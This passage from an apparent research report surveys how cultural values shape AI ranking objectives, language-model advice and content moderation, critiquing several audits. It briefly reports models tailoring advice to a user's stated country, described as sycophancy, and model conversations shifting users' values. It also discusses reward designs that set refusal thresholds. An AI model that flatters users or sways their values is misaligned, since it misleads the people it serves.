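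The developer can avoid the error by subtracting those points from B, which leaves 90 and 75, and counting them only in the cohesion term. A λ of 0.25 adds back exactly the 10 and 15 points removed. Any higher λ needs a further justification, such as Taylor's claim that some goods are good for us together. Even then, adding the two terms fits his view poorly, because he thinks culture is part of what gives individual benefits their meaning.

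### Social values in a feed

Researchers have built objectives with social terms for social media feeds. Platforms mostly rank posts by predicted engagement, such as clicks, likes and shares. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used a language model to score posts on psychologist Shalom Schwartz's 19 basic values. In the existing feeds of American users of X, formerly Twitter, values with a personal focus averaged 4.14 in strength, compared with 1.55 for values with a social focus. Pleasure and novelty scored highest. Engagement ranking therefore favors individualist values, even if nobody intended it to.

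In *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023) developed a way to deliberately add a social value to a social media AI's objective. They started with a scale that political scientists use to measure anti-democratic attitudes, whose eight components include support for partisan violence and distrust of others. They turned its definitions into rating instructions, first for people and then for a language model, and added up the eight ratings to give each post a single score. Stanford HAI's *Tuning Our Algorithmic Amplifiers* (2023) prints one of these instructions, which is to rate a message's support for partisan violence from 1 to 3. The model's scores correlated at 0.75 with human coders' scores. In an experiment with 558 Americans, moving high-scoring posts down the feed modestly reduced hostility towards the other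 party.

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) later tested the idea on real feeds. In this field experiment, 1,256 Americans used X for ten days with a browser extension. During the last seven days, the extension reordered some participants' feeds so that they saw either fewer or more political posts with at least four of the eight components. Those who saw fewer became 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and those who saw more became 2.48 degrees colder. The researchers compare each change to about three years of change in American attitudes, but the true warming could plausibly be anywhere from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees.

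Neither change had a significant effect on engagement, so the platform may have gained some cohesion while giving up little of what it normally maximises. In its commentary, Stanford HAI expects such gains to be common because platforms have not yet tried to measure most social values directly. But a week is too short to settle that, and engagement is a poor measure of how much people benefit.

Jia's and Piccardi's teams chose the social value themselves, while Jahanbakhsh and colleagues let users set a weight from −1 to 1 for each of Schwartz's values with a slider. The system multiplies a post's score on each value, from 0 to 6, by the user's weight and adds the results. If a user sets tradition at 1 and personal security at 0.25, a post that scores 4 for security ranks equally with one that scores 1 for tradition. *Alexandria* (2025) offers a larger library of 78 values that users can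 prioritise in a similar way.

When Jahanbakhsh's participants could move every slider, their feeds gained more posts about caring for others and equality than about achievement and wealth, and more about independence and novelty than about tradition and security. These Americans wanted a less self-centred feed, but not a more collectivist one, which fits Talhelm's distinction between warmth and duty. Sliders also leave the decision to the individual, even for social values, since any user can set tradition to −1. The researchers suggest that a platform could limit how far each user may depart from the rest of the population, which would give the group some say.

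### Rights as constraints

Some people would refuse to compare 100 and 40 with 90 and 60, perhaps because they believe that people have a right to political speech and that no amount of cohesion justifies violating it. Mathematically, such a right is a constraint. The platform first discards every policy that violates it and then picks the best of those that remain. If the restrictive policy removes lawful political speech, the platform must discard it whatever the value of λ. Even at λ = 10, where the restrictive policy would score 690 and the open policy 500, the platform would have to choose the open policy.

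Even a very large penalty can be outweighed, unlike a constraint. If the platform subtracted 100 points for violating the right, the restrictive policy would still score higher once λ passed 5.5. Constraints are not always individualist. A society could make a duty absolute instead of a right, for example by forbidding platforms to show mockery of the dead, however much readers enjoyed it.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes constraints in a working system. The Model Spec is the company's public account of how its models should behave. It contains hard rules, which neither users nor the businesses that build on the models can override, and defaults, which they can. For example, a user can ask the model to insult them for fun, but cannot get help with making a bomb. The model can still misapply a hard rule, because it has to judge whether a request falls under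 it. How cautious it should be in doubtful cases again depends on how bad the possible errors are.

International human rights law treats free expression as something between a weight and an absolute constraint. A state may restrict expression if the rule is clear and accessible, the aim is legitimate, and the restriction is necessary and proportionate. Necessity requires the least intrusive measure that works. Suppose a third policy puts warning labels on posts and scores 96 and 60. The restrictive policy then fails the necessity test however much a society values cohesion, because labels achieve the same cohesion while burdening individuals less.

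The Oversight Board applied this test to an Instagram video that showed dead and injured people, including children, after a strike on or near Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza. It approved a warning screen but rejected both Meta's original removal of the video and its later decision to stop recommending it to adults. When no milder measure works equally well, someone still has to weigh the competing values to judge what is proportionate.

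### Where the choices enter

Few developers write down s, h or λ. They usually make these choices indirectly, at several stages between collecting data and delivering an answer.

| Stage | Who usually decides | How visible the choice is |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The developer's engineers; in China, a national standard also applies | Low, and often nobody made a deliberate choice |
| Raters' labels | The company writes guidelines, which raters interpret | Low, because individual judgements disappear into averages |
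| Reward in fine-tuning | The developer's researchers | Very low outside the company |
| Written principles | Staff from several parts of the company | High if the company publishes them |
| Instructions at the time of use | The business that offers the product, and the user | Users see their own instructions but usually not the business's |
| Output filters | Whoever runs the service, sometimes on a government's orders | Users may notice a block but cannot see the threshold |

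Elkan proved that a developer can build a cost ratio into the training data by changing the number of harmless examples. If a method uses a threshold of 0.5, multiplying that number by four makes the method behave as though the threshold were 0.8, and cutting it to a quarter has the effect of a threshold of 0.2. With the standard methods he examined, however, this often changed the classifier very little, so he recommended training on the data as they are and setting the threshold afterwards. His reasons were technical, but an explicit threshold is also easier for an outsider to question.

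Raters have their own thresholds for labeling a post an insult. Two raters may agree about how insulting a post probably is and still label it differently, because one is more worried about wrongly accusing the writer. Their cultures may also lead them to interpret the post differently. Bakalar and colleagues estimate raters' thresholds with signal detection theory, a method from psychology that separates how well people tell two things apart from how readily they report one of them. The method requires a set of posts with reliable correct answers, which are hard to obtain when people disagree about what counts as an insult.

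The reward is the score that fine-tuning teaches a model to increase. Suppose a developer gives 1 point for an acceptable answer, subtracts 4 for one that breaks a rule, and gives 0 for refusing to answer or help. A model that learned this reward perfectly would refuse whenever the chance of breaking the rule was above 20%. The developer may not have discussed free speech, but has set the same threshold as a platform that treats missed harm as four times as bad as wrongful removal.

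Written principles are easier to examine. OpenAI lets any employee propose changes to the Model Spec, has staff from several departments approve them, and publishes the text. It also warns that the text is usually up to three months ahead of its models, and that training can teach behaviour that conflicts with it. The published principles therefore show what the company intends, but readers would have to test a model to see whether it follows them.

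When a general model is in use, a business might instruct it to emphasise family duties, and a user might ask it to stop. Under OpenAI's rules, the business's instruction normally takes priority. OpenAI has promised not to use such instructions to compromise objectivity in its own products, including ChatGPT, but that promise does not cover every business that builds on its models.

Filters act last, on posts or on a model's finished answers. Son (2022) notes in *Reliable Decision from Multiple Subtasks through Threshold Optimization* that platforms commonly train and deploy separate moderation models because policies vary by country and product. A cheaper arrangement is for one outside service to score each item for features such as weapons or rude gestures, and for each platform to set its own thresholds for those scores. Two countries' policies can then differ only in a short list of thresholds,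 which a regulator could ask to see.

### Who defines harm and cohesion

The threshold rule depends on the probability of harm, so someone has to define harm first. Meta's systems removed the Al-Shifa video under a rule against showing visible internal organs, then automatically rejected the user's appeal because the classifier was highly confident. Meta later could not determine whether the video showed any organs. It concluded that even if the video did, it should have stayed up behind a warning screen, because the user had shared it to raise awareness of the violence. Raising the threshold might have kept the post up, but it would not have corrected the definition. Bakalar and colleagues leave it to the people who write policy to decide such questions, including what counts as bullying and which groups deserve special protection.

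Cohesion is even easier to define in a self-serving way. A platform could measure it by how much strangers trust one another, how warmly rival groups feel about each other, or how few angry posts appear. If it counts angry posts, deleting them raises the cohesion score even if people become angrier in private. A government that wanted to silence its critics could choose this measure and claim to be respecting its people's preference for harmony. Piccardi's team avoided the problem by asking participants how they felt about the other party.

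But that question assumes a country with two main parties. The separate eight-part scale that the team used to pick out posts makes the same assumption, since one component is opposition to bipartisan cooperation. Neither would make much sense in a one-party state or a parliament with a dozen parties. A developer who used them in every country would be applying an American idea of what holds a society together.

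The difficulty remains when a language model applies the definitions. In Jahanbakhsh and colleagues' tests, the model's scores were on average slightly closer to the human consensus than an individual rater's were. But the researchers warn that the labels may overrepresent Western values, and they tested the feeds only on people in the United States. Agreement with a consensus is also only as informative as the choice of raters. If raters in Ohio gave a post 1 out of 6 for respect and raters in Java gave it 5, a model that learned to answer 3 would match the average but be wrong about how raters in either place saw the post.

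## Whose values do present language models show?

Companies rarely publish the rewards and rater guidelines used to train a model, so outsiders have to infer its values from what it writes. The simplest method is to give the model a survey that people in many countries have already answered, so that its answers can easily be compared with theirs. But a model's survey answers are a poor guide to the advice it gives, so researchers also present it with dilemmas and have people or other language models score the replies. Some researchers search real conversations for the values a model expresses, which captures ordinary use but provides no human population for comparison. Others give people and models the same writing task and compare the results.

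### Advice to users in ten countries

In April 2026 Jeripity Venkata compared language models' answers to ten dilemmas with survey data. The users in the dilemmas had to decide, for example, whether to leave a degree that their parents had chosen, give up a job after marriage, accept an arranged match or move abroad as the eldest child of ageing parents. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash gave 840 answers to users in ten countries and never refused. Two other language models, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, scored each answer from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). Jeripity Venkata averaged the two scores and subtracted the average answer that people in the user's country gave to a related World Values Survey question, rescaled to run from 1 to 5.

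On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the survey. The gap was 0.92 for GPT-5.4, 0.89 for Claude and 0.46 for Gemini. By country, it was 1.85 for Nigeria and 0.82 for India. Japan was the only country where the advice was more collectivist than the survey, by 0.43 points, which Jeripity Venkata attributes to an outdated image of Japan in the training text. By topic, the gap was widest for a wife's career (1.85) and an arranged marriage (1.78). On whether to challenge a manager's bad decision, however, the models were 0.26 points more deferential than the survey scores. They may have learned this caution from personnel guides and management forums.

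The table shows each country's average over the ten dilemmas, calculated from the audit's published scores. The gaps were rounded after subtraction.

| Country | Survey score | Advice score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 2.1 | 3.9 | +1.9 |
| Russia | 2.8 | 4.0 | +1.2 |
| China | 2.5 | 3.7 | +1.2 |
| Brazil | 3.2 | 4.1 | +0.9 |
| India | 2.2 | 3.0 | +0.8 |
| Germany | 3.5 | 4.2 | +0.7 |
| United States | 3.6 | 4.2 | +0.6 |
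| South Korea | 3.3 | 3.9 | +0.5 |
| Mexico | 3.5 | 3.7 | +0.2 |
| Japan | 4.1 | 3.7 | −0.4 |

Jeripity Venkata names Nigeria and India as the countries with the largest gaps, but these figures put Russia and China ahead of India. The advice varies much less between countries than the survey scores do. Nigerians and South Koreans received about equally individualist advice, yet the gap is more than three times as wide for Nigeria. The ranking of countries therefore depends mainly on the survey scores, which have serious faults.

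### What the survey scores measure

Jeripity Venkata lists five survey questions by number and labels them authority, gender roles, divorce, obedience and religion. Only the religion label matches the question with that number in the World Values Survey questionnaire. The question labelled "authority" is about how much confidence people have in the government, the one labelled "gender roles" is about how much they have in universities, and the one labelled "obedience" is about whether men make better business executives than women. The question labelled "divorce" is about whether greater respect for authority would be a good thing, and its entry in IHSN's online catalogue of the survey's data, *World Values Survey* (2024), has the same wording.

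The scores fit the questionnaire's wording better than the audit's labels, so the mistake probably isn't confined to the labels. Germany scores 2.35 on "divorce" and Japan 5.00, which would be strange if the question were about divorce. On "authority" China scores 1.00 and Mexico 5.00, as one would expect of a question about trust in the government. The audit therefore seems to have compared advice about a wife's career with her country's trust in universities. The questionnaire also asks whether adult children have a duty to provide long-term care for their parents, which would have suited the eldest child's dilemma much better.

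Japan's reversal depends heavily on this choice of questions. Japan scores 5.00 on both religion and respect for authority, which together represent four of the ten dilemmas. On the other three questions it averages 3.46, behind Mexico, the United States, Brazil and Germany. Jeripity Venkata left out the three dilemmas about marriage and gender but kept the two about religion, and the reversal grew slightly, to −0.48. The models' answers may well reflect a stereotype of Japan. But East Asia scores above North America on Talhelm's measure of duty to close family and friends, so advice that gives a Japanese user's family some extra weight isn't necessarily out of date.

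The rescaling also casts doubt on the comparison between models and populations. According to the audit, 1 and 5 are the ends of each question's answer scale. If so, Japan's 5.00 on religion would mean that every Japanese respondent called religion "not at all important". The formula more probably gave 1 and 5 to the countries with the lowest and highest averages. A 5 from the survey would then mean "the most secular country in the data", while a 5 from the judges means "strongly individualist advice", so the difference between the two scores would not measure how far a model is from a population.

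Even a better survey question might not predict what people think of a particular choice. *Whose Norms?* (2026) measured how often people in five countries let personal preference decide, in questions about their own choices and in judgements about social norms. Brazilians did so in 42% of personal choices and Americans in 23%, although Brazil scores 38 on a Hofstede-style individualism scale and the United States 91.

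The judges also have weaknesses. Their scores correlate at 0.575, so each judge's scores account for only about a third of the variation in the other's. Their instructions named the user's country, so they could have scored the same sentence differently for a Nigerian and a German. Jeripity Venkata worries that the judges share the models' individualist lean and that this inflated the scores. The same lean could also have lowered them, because the judges might rate individualist advice as balanced.

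Some of the findings don't depend on the survey. The advice averaged above the judges' midpoint of 3 in every country, though only slightly in India. The averages calculated from the published gaps are about 4.3 for advice about a wife's career and about 3.1 for advice about challenging a manager, so the contrast between private life and work remains.

It is less clear what the lean consists of, because several of the users say they want the individualist option. One wife writes that she does not want to give up her career, and a student wants to leave a degree they hate. None of the dilemmas involves someone who wants to stay near their parents while friends urge them to go. A model that sided with whoever was asking would therefore look individualist here, and might look collectivist if the wishes were reversed.

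### The user's language and stated country

Most users don't say where they are from, but the language they write in gives a clue. To separate the effect of language from that of a stated country, Jeripity Venkata gave the models each dilemma in the local language without a country, in the local language with a sentence such as "I am from India", and in English with the same sentence. The last two versions differ only in language, so comparing them isolates its effect. An English version without a country served as a baseline for American users only.

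With the country held constant, using the local language made Claude's advice 0.14 points more collectivist and Gemini's 0.14 points more individualist. GPT-5.4 showed no significant difference. The effects are small, and machine translation may have changed the tone of some dilemmas.

Naming the country often mattered more. Every Nigerian version was in English, so a change of language cannot explain why adding "I am from Nigeria" lowered the average from 4.17 to about 3.8. In Spanish, "I am from Mexico" lowered it from 4.05 to 3.52. But the models did not treat every country as collectivist. Naming Germany in German barely changed the score, and naming Brazil in Portuguese raised it.

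Jeripity Venkata describes GPT-5.4's response to a stated country as a form of sycophancy, meaning that it tells users what they seem to want to hear. That may be too harsh, because someone who mentions their country may want advice that fits it. But a woman in Lagos who mentions Nigeria to give context about the job market has not asked for advice suited to the average Nigerian.

Other researchers disagree about how much language alone matters. Lu, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, found that GPT was more interdependent in Chinese than in English on a large set of measures. Their tasks went far beyond the insurance slogans. According to MIT Sloan, the models rated statements such as "I respect decisions made by my group" and chose between pairs of circles whose overlap represented closeness to family or colleagues. They also judged whether someone's behaviour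 came from personality or circumstances. Baidu's Chinese model ERNIE showed the same shift as GPT.

Kun Sun and Rong Wang tried to repeat this with eight newer models and 30 to 60 items in each of their main experiments, compared with 4 to 12 in the original tasks. In *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, they report almost no overall effect of language. A few models shifted on single tasks, but none did so consistently.

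The re-test gives strong reason not to generalise from two models, but it isn't an exact repetition. Lu's team had not released its test items, so Sun and Wang wrote new ones, and they required the models to give reasons for their answers. In the task about personality and circumstances, they told the models, in both languages, to respond as an average Chinese person. If a stated identity affects a model more than language does, that instruction could hide a difference between the languages.

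Longer answers do carry traces of the user's language. In *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026), researchers translated answers from other languages into English and asked a language model which culture each reflected. The model matched most answers to their original language. So a model may draw its examples and assumptions from the user's language even if its ratings on a seven-point scale stay the same.

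### Real conversations, stories and examples

Conversations from ordinary use avoid some of the artificiality of tests. *Values in the Wild* (2025), by Huang, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic, presents a privacy-preserving method for extracting the values that Claude 3 and 3.5 models stated or showed in hundreds of thousands of conversations. The study identified 3,307 values without starting from a set list, as a questionnaire would. Jeripity Venkata cites it as evidence that Claude emphasises personal autonomy and helping individuals to act. But the result also depends on who uses Claude and what for. A model often used to help people with their own projects will express the value of enabling them, regardless of what it would say to someone torn between a job and caring for a sick father.

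Comparing models with human writing removes that problem because both do the same task. Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, collected the morals that people drew from stories in 14 pairings of language and culture, and had models including GPT-4o and Gemini write morals too. The models' morals were close in meaning to the human ones, and human evaluators preferred them. But they varied much less across languages and concentrated on a narrower set of widely shared values. A reader in any one country might not notice this loss of variety, because it shows only when countries are compared.

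Models show a different kind of narrowing when they have to pick an example. Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, wrote 1,320 questions, such as what values shape family life, translated them into 24 languages and told eight models to choose the place themselves. The models usually chose a country where the language of the question is official. When they chose a different country, five of the eight named Japan most often, two named the United States most often, and one had a tie.

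Models seem to favour Japan only when they have to name a place. *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026) gave models requests that didn't specify a culture, and found that the models overwhelmingly defaulted to English-speaking cultures. Choosing Japan as an example also doesn't mean that a model holds Japanese values.

Fernandez de Landa and colleagues also looked for the training stage at which this concentration appears. Using English questions, they compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with fine-tuned versions of the same models. Their main measure was entropy, which here runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model's answers are spread more evenly over countries. Entropy was lower after fine-tuning in 11 of 12 comparisons. Because the developers of the OLMo models release intermediate versions, the researchers could also compare stages within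 fine-tuning. In one OLMo model, entropy fell from 0.84 to 0.63 after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, and later training raised it only to 0.64. Entropy fell even though the model named more countries than before, 151 instead of 102, because it named a few of them far more often.

Base models may not be culturally neutral either. *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2021 test, before heavy fine-tuning was common, in which researchers had the base version of GPT-3 summarise laws, speeches and philosophical works from several countries. More than 93% of the model's training data was in English. Its summaries presented Australia's gun policy as a threat to liberty, Angela Merkel's appeal for humanitarian treatment of refugees as a case for immigration control, and Simone de Beauvoir's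 feminist criticism as dating advice. They preserved the values in United Nations and UNESCO documents better, perhaps because many governments had already negotiated the wording. These are hand-picked examples from a model that no longer exists, but they show that an American framing can come from the first stage of training. Fine-tuning may then narrow the range of countries a model refers to without being the source of all its values.

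### Does a model share its developer's outlook?

Some evidence suggests that a model's values depend on where it was developed. PsyPost's *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*, which appears to describe a study by Maarten Buyl and colleagues, reports that models from Arabic-speaking countries often favoured people associated with free-market economics and differed from Western models on social issues. The language of the question also mattered, and the same model often showed different ideological leanings in Chinese and English.

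A developer's country predicts little about a model's broader cultural values. Tunguz (2026) reports that *The Economist* gave 25 models the World Values Survey. Most landed in the self-expression half of the cultural map, whichever company had made them. Google's Gemini and Alibaba's Qwen were close together, while two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were far apart. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compares how well three models answered on behalf of 63 invented people from three countries. The fit depended on the combination of model and country, but models did not always do better for their developer's country, since Google's Gemma did slightly better for Chinese people than for Americans. The researchers attribute this to the shape of the answer distributions, because models' typical answers happened to resemble the Chinese ones.

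The two sets of results are compatible. A company can easily train a model to be careful about the company's own government, or to praise certain politicians, without changing what the model tells people about marriage. So a model's political answers are a poor measure of its family values, and vice versa.

### How stable are the measurements?

All of these studies assume that a model has values stable enough to measure. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested that assumption by giving five leading models 180 survey questions and changing only the layout, for example by reversing the order of the answer options or asking for a number instead of the full text. These changes often moved the answers by more than the typical difference between one country and the average in the human data (a standard deviation of 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1).

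The same study also gave the models a hiring task, in which they chose between a more individualist and a more collectivist version of a cover letter. Their preference changed significantly with the number of points on the rating scale and with the role they played (hiring manager, job applicant or career coach). It did not change significantly when they rated each letter separately instead of comparing the two, or when they had to give reasons first. The effect of the role is weaker evidence of instability than the other effects, because a career coach and a hiring manager might reasonably want different letters.

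A single design choice in an experiment can create a finding. Earlier research had suggested that GPT-4o valued human lives differently depending on nationality. Khan and colleagues reproduced unequal preferences when they made the model choose a side, but when they added a neutral option, it chose that option every time.

The researchers also tested whether a model could answer as people from a given country would when instructed to. Its answers differed from the human answers about six times as much as the countries' answers differed from one another, and still about twice as much after the researchers optimised the instructions. This comparison somewhat disadvantages the models, because national averages differ less than individual people do. Other work found that naming a country helps, but unevenly. In *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026),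 it moved one open model 4.29 units closer to Jordan on the cultural map but only 0.14 units closer to the United States, which the model was already nearer to.

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, measured the noise directly. They put the ten questions behind the cultural map to 12 models, repeating them with different random seeds and 30 versions of the instructions. For each model and question they calculated:

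noise ratio = (variation between repeats + variation between wordings) / variation between models

The noise was larger than the typical difference between models in 49 of the 117 cases (42%) where the ratio of the two could be calculated. Changing the tone of the instructions from neutral to friendly or combative moved one model by 2.4 units on the cultural map, as far as some countries are from each other. Some models refused to answer the questions that best separate cultures. Llama gave no answer on whether homosexuality or abortion is justifiable, and AceGPT, a model built for Arabic speakers, gave none on national pride, so neither could be placed on the map.

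The ratio divides by the differences between models, so a high value means that researchers cannot reliably tell one model from another. They may still be able to tell the models from the world's population. If every model leaned the same way by the same amount, the ratio would be very high despite that shared lean. All ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place, including four developed in China, fell in the self-expression half of the map.

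That shared lean is the best-supported result in this literature. Nguyen and Ahmad warn that it may partly reflect the test, because they asked only ten questions, all in English. But Jeripity Venkata's advice scores, which come from longer questions in several languages, point in a similar direction. The map and the advice scores don't measure quite the same thing, because the map doesn't directly cover duties to family. Rankings of individual models and exact distances from a country deserve much less confidence. But Khan and colleagues say their work doesn't make such evaluations fundamentally invalid. They recommend that researchers register their methods in advance and have others try to break the results.

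Advice that leans towards certain values may also affect the person who reads it. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), 50 participants read dilemmas adapted from real Reddit posts, wrote advice to the person in each one and then completed a values questionnaire. After they talked with a language model, their priorities shifted temporarily towards personal concerns and away from social ones. Participants had already read a point written by AI before the baseline measurement, so the result measures only the added effect of conversation.

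## How do people and laws in different countries draw the limits of speech?

Content moderation turns differences in values into enforced rules. Individualism and collectivism do not fully explain how people think about speech. They predict that people in individualist countries will tolerate more offensive material than people elsewhere, and that their laws will protect more of it. This fits the United States fairly well but not several other countries.

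### Support for removing a hateful post

Theocharis, Kosmidis and colleagues (2026), in *Ideology and free speech values predict content moderation preferences*, showed a hateful post to 13,475 people in ten democracies: Australia, Brazil, France, Germany, Greece, Slovakia, South Africa, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. The post, which they adapted from an example in X's moderation rules, called for certain people to be punished and described them as "filthy animals". The researchers randomly varied whether it attacked someone for their ethnicity or skin colour, their gender or their sexual orientation. Participants chose what a platform such as Facebook or X should do: leave the post alone, label it, show it to fewer people, remove it, or suspend the account.

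About 72% of participants chose removal or suspension, and about 7% would have left the post alone. Support for removal or suspension was 82.1% in France, over 81% in Brazil and similarly high in South Africa, but only 56.1% in the United States. About 14% of Americans wanted the platform to do nothing, compared with 3% to 4% of Brazilians and South Africans. The characteristic that the post attacked made little difference overall, but it mattered to Americans more than to most. About 48% of Americans favoured removal when the post attacked someone's gender, and about 60% when it attacked their ethnicity or sexual orientation.

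Political ideology divided people within most countries. People near the right end of the left–right scale were less likely to favour removal than those near the left end, by 14 percentage points in France and 24 in the United Kingdom. The difference was not significant in South Africa or Slovakia. Before seeing the post, participants had also placed themselves on a scale from 0 (free speech first) to 100 (protection from harm first), and their position predicted their answers in all ten countries. The gap between people near the two ends of this scale ranged from 11 points in Slovakia to 30 in Sweden and the United States.

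That 30-point gap among Americans is slightly larger than the 26-point gap between the American and French averages. The comparison is a little unfair because it compares people near opposite ends of a scale with two national averages. Even so, a platform could learn at least as much from a user's view of free speech as from whether the user is American or French.

The country differences do not follow individualism either. Hofstede scored France as individualist and Brazil as collectivist, yet the French and the Brazilians gave almost the same answer. Swedes answered most like Americans, which Theocharis and colleagues connect with the unusually strong constitutional protection of speech in both countries. The post attacked a person, so people who wanted it removed may have been thinking of that person's dignity rather than social harmony. The study included no Asian country and did not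 ask about blasphemy, secession or insults to officials, where concern for the group would probably matter more.

### What people want from an AI system's answers

People may apply different standards to text written by a machine. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) reports a March 2024 survey of 1,756 Americans and 1,800 Germans, who rated how important four features were to them when choosing an AI service. The table shows the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

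| Feature | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate and reliable results | 6.02 | 5.14 |
| Measures against illegal, dangerous or harmful content | 5.65 | 5.29 |
| Efforts to reduce bias | 5.54 | 4.75 |
| Encouragement of positive social values | 4.55 | 4.43 |

Americans rated the first three features as more important than Germans did, and the small difference on the fourth was not significant. Americans were the least willing to remove a hateful post, yet they cared more than Germans about stopping an AI system from producing harmful content. People who strongly supported free speech also rated safety measures slightly higher than others did, whereas earlier studies of social media had often found such people more opposed to moderation.

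Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that people may not see AI output as equivalent to human speech. On that view, a chatbot's refusal doesn't silence anyone. A simpler explanation is that the survey asked how important each feature was, not what people would give up for it. Someone can call both safety and open discussion very important until a model refuses to discuss a subject they care about. The researchers also let respondents interpret "harmful" for themselves, and a person who pictured bomb-making instructions would answer differently from one who pictured a rude joke.

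Experience with AI may explain part of the national difference. When surveyed, 26.8% of the Germans and 10.8% of the Americans said they never used AI applications, and the Germans who used AI most had preferences closest to the Americans'. More people use AI now, so the gap may have narrowed. The survey still gives developers a reason not to copy what a country's users want from Facebook when setting a model's refusals.

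### How raters judge the same comment

Companies learn what people find offensive more often from raters than from opinion polls. *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) reports how 4,309 people in 21 countries rated English-language social media comments. Each judged 40 comments on a five-point scale. Raters in Arab countries and Latin America reported the most offence, while those in Oceania and in a group made up of China, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam reported the least. Giving half of the raters a definition of extremely offensive language reduced the regional differences but did not remove them.

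Differences between countries accounted for only 2.9% of the variation in the ratings and differences between regions for 0.7%, while differences between individuals accounted for 39.5%. The team also gave the raters a questionnaire about their moral concerns. Raters who cared more than others in their country about protecting people from harm, or about bodily and spiritual purity, reported more offence. A country's average level of these concerns had no significant effect.

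Raters from countries with higher Hofstede scores for individualism also reported more offence, and Chinese raters reported the least, which contradicts the idea that individualists are harder to offend. But Davani and colleagues recruited only 176 people in China, all of whom had to be fluent in English and two-thirds of whom were between 30 and 50. Insults may also hurt less in a foreign language. Another of the study's measures showed the opposite pattern. People in countries culturally closer to the United States tended to report less offence, although this was significant only when the team left out the Chinese data. With only 21 countries, neither pattern is secure. People can also take offence at a comment without wanting it removed.

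These differences can end up in moderation software. Davani and colleagues compared their raters with Perspective, a tool that automatically scores how toxic comments are. Perspective agreed most with raters in Latin America and the Arab countries, and least with those in Oceania and the East Asian group. The researchers suggest that this may be because the industry recruits many of its raters in the Global South. They assume that North American websites are the main users of the English version, so those sites may be applying the sense of what is rude held by people elsewhere.

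#### A small effect that changes some labels

Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, looked for the same effect in other collections of safety ratings. Their search of major conferences produced 1,062 candidates, but they found only eight datasets that recorded both the raters' demographics and where they came from. One of these was the dataset by Davani's team. The researchers placed each rater in a cultural zone on Inglehart and Welzel's map and treated a rating as a sum:

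rating = overall average + effects of age, gender and ethnicity + effect of cultural zone + the rater's own strictness + the item's severity + noise

Adding the cultural zone improved the predictions in six of the eight datasets, so people of the same age, gender and ethnicity tend to judge safety somewhat differently if they come from different zones. But on average, the zone reduced the unexplained differences between raters by only 4.64%. Half of that average comes from a single dataset in which raters from each country judged their own set of images, so the zone's effect there may partly reflect differences between the images. Differences between raters are also only part of the total variation. If they make up about 40% of it, as in the earlier study, the zone accounts for less than 2% of the total.

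Even a small effect can change the label on a borderline item. If 45% of people in one culture and 55% in another consider a comment unsafe, a majority vote labels it safe in the first and unsafe in the second. To count such cases, Saakyan and colleagues divided the cultural map into four quadrants and looked for items that a majority in exactly one quadrant would probably call unsafe. In most of the datasets, roughly 10% of items met this test. A company that recruited no raters from the quadrant that would object to an item would label it safe.

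Which countries' raters object more depends on the comment. One commenter angrily asked how many decades the Catholic Church would need to "wise up". None of eight raters from secular countries with self-expression values called the comment harmful, but all five from traditional countries with self-expression values did. In another post, a user praised Uganda for fighting homosexuality. Eleven of 15 raters from secular countries with self-expression values objected, compared with one of five from secular countries with survival values.

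Some of the 10% is probably due to chance, because the method accepts as few as three raters per quadrant. If a fifth of the people in every quadrant considered an item unsafe, the quadrants would not differ. With three randomly chosen raters from each, the method would still flag that item as culturally sensitive about 6.5% of the time. Most of the datasets had more raters per item, which lowers this risk. At least some of the disagreement is real, because when the researchers set a stricter threshold, the share of sensitive items fell to about 3%, while false alarms in this example would fall to about 0.4%.

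Calling these items "missed" also assumes that one quadrant's objection makes an item unsafe for everyone. The researchers chose this rule because they considered missed harm the more serious error. For the comment on the Catholic Church, the rule would let the most reverent group of raters decide what all the others may read. The finding is a good reason to recruit raters from more places, but a company would still have to decide what to do when the raters disagree.

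Language models cannot yet replace the missing raters. When Saakyan and colleagues had four models predict each quadrant's judgements, the models did not consistently do better than a rule that called every item unsafe. Fine-tuned models were more useful for finding comments the quadrants were likely to disagree on, so that people could review those first.

### The United States protects the platform's choice

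Laws determine who may restrict speech and which speech they may restrict. The First Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits the government, but not private companies, from abridging freedom of speech. Since *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the government may punish advocacy of violence or lawbreaking only if the speech is meant to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to do so. The post about "filthy animals" would probably be lawful in the United States, but Facebook is still allowed to delete it.

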